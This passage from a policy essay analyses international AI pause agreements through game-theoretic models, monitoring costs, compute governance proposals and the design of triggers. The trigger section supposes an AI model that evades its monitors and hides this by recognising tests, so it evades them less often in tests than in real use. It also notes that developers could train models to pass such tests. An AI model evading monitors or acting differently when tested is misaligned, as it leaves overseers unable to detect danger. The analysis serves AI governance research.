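Besides RAND's one-shot game, Abraham and colleagues model a race with many rounds, each of which could represent a quarter of a year. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If it arrives, the game ends with the same payoffs as before. If not, each country collects an interim return from the AI it has so far, and both choose again.

One way to sustain restraint is a strategy known as grim trigger. Both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, and from then on both race. With g as before, RAND's condition for this to work simplifies to

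c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p)g + p(F − D)

Here C is each country's interim return per round when both hold back, D is the return when both race, and F is the return to a country that races while its rival holds back. The left side is what a country that cheats loses, because it brings on the danger c and earns D instead of C in later rounds. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. The right side is what the country gains, which is a 1 − p chance that AGI arrives while it is ahead, and otherwise one round of extra returns.

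If interim returns are the same at either pace, the condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)g. With c = 10 and g = 16, restraint can hold if p is above 37.5%, although it never could in the one-shot game. Repetition helps because a cheater keeps its head start only until the rival responds, while the danger from racing lasts until AGI arrives.

This assumes that the rival notices after one round. If it takes k rounds, the head start matters whenever AGI arrives within those k rounds, so restraint requires c > (1 − pᵏ)g. With c at 10, that sets a limit on how slow detection can be:

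| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round (p) | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 rounds |
| 70% | 2 rounds |
| 50% | 1 round |
| 30% | None is fast enough |

A finding that AGI is close weakens the threat of renewed racing, because there may be no time left to carry it out. The problem is worse if both countries know which round is the last. If racing benefits each of them in that round and nobody can punish it afterwards, both will race. The threat then can't deter racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

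Earnings before AGI arrives could also undermine restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is probably far off, cooperation is stable if both countries earn more per round by holding back than by racing. But AI companies may well earn more by racing. With p at 90%, c at 10 and F equal to D, restraint fails if racing brings each country more than about 0.93 extra per round, on a scale where reaching AGI first is worth 100. Raising c to 25 raises that limit to 2.6. A more alarming assessment can therefore make governments willing to give up more revenue, but still only a limited amount.

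### A pause that runs down

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long such a deal could last by simulating a leader and a follower during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simulation, a leader going at full speed gets through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from its own systems. Computing power doubles every six months.

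The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Most of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as the gap closes. Several of these figures are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrative. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, so the paper is also a small example of AI-assisted risk analysis.

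During a pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If both countries race, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month mutual pause lowers it to 27%, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. The rival's cooperation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause, since a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead.

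The results for longer pauses depend heavily on how the danger ends. Gan's main assumption is that it ends for both countries once either completes the takeoff, perhaps because the winner can intervene against the other's dangerous systems. The alternative is that each country's AI remains dangerous until that country completes its own takeoff.

| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger ends separately in each country |
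|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The second column is much worse because the follower carries on after the leader has finished, and Gan assumes that the follower builds safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. If the follower matched that rate, the 94% would fall to 62%. Sharing safety methods could therefore matter as much as the length of the pause.

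Assessors would have to decide which column is closer to the truth, and the choice is politically awkward. A pause looks most effective if the winner could end the danger inside its rival's data centres. But a winner able to do that could probably do much else to its rival, so under the same assumption the follower has the most reason to fear what comes after the pause.

A pause also becomes harder to police as it goes on. Chips keep accumulating, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. In the simulation, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch the leader. One that starts a year later needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond.

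Gan puts these times into a game in which a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. If the rival catches a secret advance in time, both race. At the start, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Monitoring that good costs each country 0.86, leaving 1.64, which is still better than racing. After 24 months, the monitoring needed costs 1.80 and leaves only 0.70, so both countries would rather race. The balance tips at month 18.9, but that date is sensitive to the assumptions:

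| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| Countries take two months to respond to cheating | 10.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never worth starting |

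The governments in this game believe that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If they believed the simulation's own figure of 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous, so the pause would be worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A very alarming finding can therefore weaken the threat that deters cheating if a second racer makes the race more dangerous. RAND's model does not have this problem, because a second racer adds no danger there.

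A reassuring finding shortens the pause for a different reason. If a race carried a 28% risk, the threat to restart it would be credible from the beginning, but cooperation would bring so little benefit that monitoring would stop being worthwhile almost immediately.

Gan assigns values to survival and control without evidence to guide them, so the dates are not forecasts. The game also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. In the main simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader but still finishes the takeoff second, so cheating is tempting there only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

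### What has to exist before the finding

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could accept a finding and discover that they can no longer act on it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, but much of his argument would also apply to a milder slowdown.

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The files of a leading open model total about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would still have no way to prove that no copies remained. It is therefore much easier to stop a dangerous model from being trained than to contain it later, and a finding that comes after training may be too late.

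Barnett wants governments to prepare in five ways:

- Find out where existing AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location.
- Keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places.
- Develop monitors that can distinguish training a model from running one, and that a hostile state cannot defeat.
- Make developers report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips.
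- Begin talks with rivals, for instance by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

None of this would halt AI development. Barnett recommends starting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

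That range matters for any limit based on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². If a dangerous capability currently takes 10²⁶ operations, developers could reach it within the 10²⁴ limit in about four years at the slowest estimated rate of progress, or in just over one year at the fastest.

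The draft agreement therefore restricts some research as well, though companies could still sell access to existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how an authority, perhaps with staff from the signatory countries, could check compliance. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what a researcher is thinking about.

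### Designing a trigger

A trigger is a finding that rivals agree in advance will set off a particular response. They have to settle what the finding is, who makes it, what both sides must then do, for how long, and what ends the response.

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, but it is only a rough guide to danger. In a review of existing proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an "unacceptable risk" threshold that developers could not cross until adequate safeguards existed. This threshold is closer to what governments care about, but it leaves much more room for argument. Governments could combine the two approaches by using a joint assessment's estimates of danger to reset the computing limit every few months, and having inspectors check only that limit.

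A trigger could also depend on how a model behaves, as in this invented example:

| Term | What the countries agree |
|---|---|
| Finding | A model evades its monitors in more than 5% of test runs |
| Who makes it | Both countries' AI institutes, running the same tests inside the developer's data centre |
| If one institute reports it | Both countries stop their largest training runs for up to 30 days and retest the model together |
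| If both report it | Both countries stop those runs for at least six months and continue safety research |
| What ends the longer pause | Both institutes measure a rate below 2% in two successive rounds of tests |

The two levels of response reflect a trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two independent AI systems, that there is a 20% chance of severe danger and that each institute is right 80% of the time. A justified pause is worth 25 to each country. The best rule then depends on the cost of a needless one:

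| Rule | Severe dangers caught | False alarms when there is no severe danger | Average value if a needless pause costs 5 | Average value if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if either institute reports danger | 96% | 36% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Pause only if both do | 64% | 4% | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Under the first rule, 60% of pauses would be needless, but it is still the better rule when a needless pause does little harm. It therefore suits the 30-day hold, while the stricter rule suits the six-month pause. Liu Chong similarly proposes responses that strengthen and weaken with the risk.

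Suppose one institute reports an evasion rate of 7% and the other reports 3%. Both countries stop their largest training runs. During the joint retest, investigators find that the first institute's software counted crashed runs as evasions, and that the true rate is 3%. Training resumes after three weeks. If the first report had triggered the full pause, developers would have lost at least six months, and both governments would have been slower to believe the next alarm.

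A missed danger is harder to correct. Suppose a model evades its monitors 12% of the time in real use but only about 3% of the time in tests, because it recognises most of them. Neither institute would report a danger, so the countries would need another way to start the 30-day hold, such as a serious incident in real use or a whistleblower's report.

Ending a pause is as contentious as starting one. If the pause lapses unless both governments renew it, either can end it by refusing. If it continues until both agree to stop, either can prolong it, and the government that is ahead might do so to preserve its lead. A fixed end date avoids both problems but invites cheating as the date approaches. Tying the end to test results is probably better, because neither government knows which month will be the last. But it gives developers a strong motive to pass the tests without making their models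 safer.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally rules out withdrawal from a treaty that has no provision for it, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A cautious government might therefore refuse to sign a pause treaty that has no withdrawal clause.

### When a finding becomes expensive

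As long as an assessment is advisory, a developer loses little if its model evades monitoring in 5.1% of tests instead of 4.9%. If exceeding 5% can halt its training runs, the difference may be worth billions of dollars. The developer then has reason to train the model to pass that particular test, dispute the scoring or delay the inspectors. A rival that wants time to catch up has reason to want the model to fail. Even honest evidence becomes suspect, as American scientists found in 1959 when their new seismic data implied that a nuclear test ban would need more inspections.

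The best argument for keeping the assessment advisory is that assessors would face less pressure and governments could take part without knowing what they might have to give up. But after each finding, both governments would have to decide again whether to hold back, and each would have to guess what the other would decide.

A binding trigger settles those expectations in advance. No court could force the United States or China to obey it, so in practice "binding" means that if one side stops complying, the other will too. Still, a government that ignores an agreed trigger plainly breaks its word, so its rival is less likely to put this down to an honest difference of opinion than if the government had only ignored advice.

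Rivals could combine the two by keeping the broad estimate of danger advisory and binding themselves only to a few narrow tests. The people estimating c would then be under less pressure, and a quarrel over one test need not discredit the whole assessment. But narrow tests can miss dangers they weren't designed to find, so assessors would need a regular opportunity to recommend new tests.

### Whether verification or a shared assessment should come first

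A sceptic could argue that a lasting slowdown depends almost entirely on verification and that shared assessments are a distraction. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply mistrusted each other, yet they accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, and they did not need a joint panel to establish that nuclear weapons were dangerous. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring prolongs the pause by about 13 months without changing anyone's view of the risk.

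The opposing view is that nobody will build serious verification until governments agree on the danger. Engineers and lawyers have already produced detailed designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs and concludes that what is missing is the collective will to build it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. Barnett thinks leaders would probably refuse intrusive inspections today but might accept them if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The nuclear example also supports this view, since both superpowers already took the danger for granted.

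Gan's formulas suggest that the two sides are describing parts of the same bargain. Governments can spend on monitoring only up to what they gain by cooperating, and much of that gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe. When both believe that a race carries a 40% risk, each gains 1.5 from cooperation. If both put the risk at 20%, the gain falls to 0.9, and no pause is worth starting unless monitoring becomes about 30% cheaper. A shared assessment can therefore make governments willing to spend more on verification, and cheaper verification can make a pause worthwhile at a lower estimated risk.

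Some verification can start before rivals agree on a finding. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to halt AI development if governments decide to. They say the need for one should be uncontroversial. That seems optimistic, because tracking chips for this purpose would also help Washington enforce its export controls against China. But agreed rules for reporting incidents and research on monitoring would cost little and would not commit anyone to a pause.

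Inspections of military data centres, however, probably do have to wait for the shared finding. The main risk then is that evidence strong enough to persuade both governments arrives only after chips have spread too widely to track, or after training needs so little computing power that it can be hidden.
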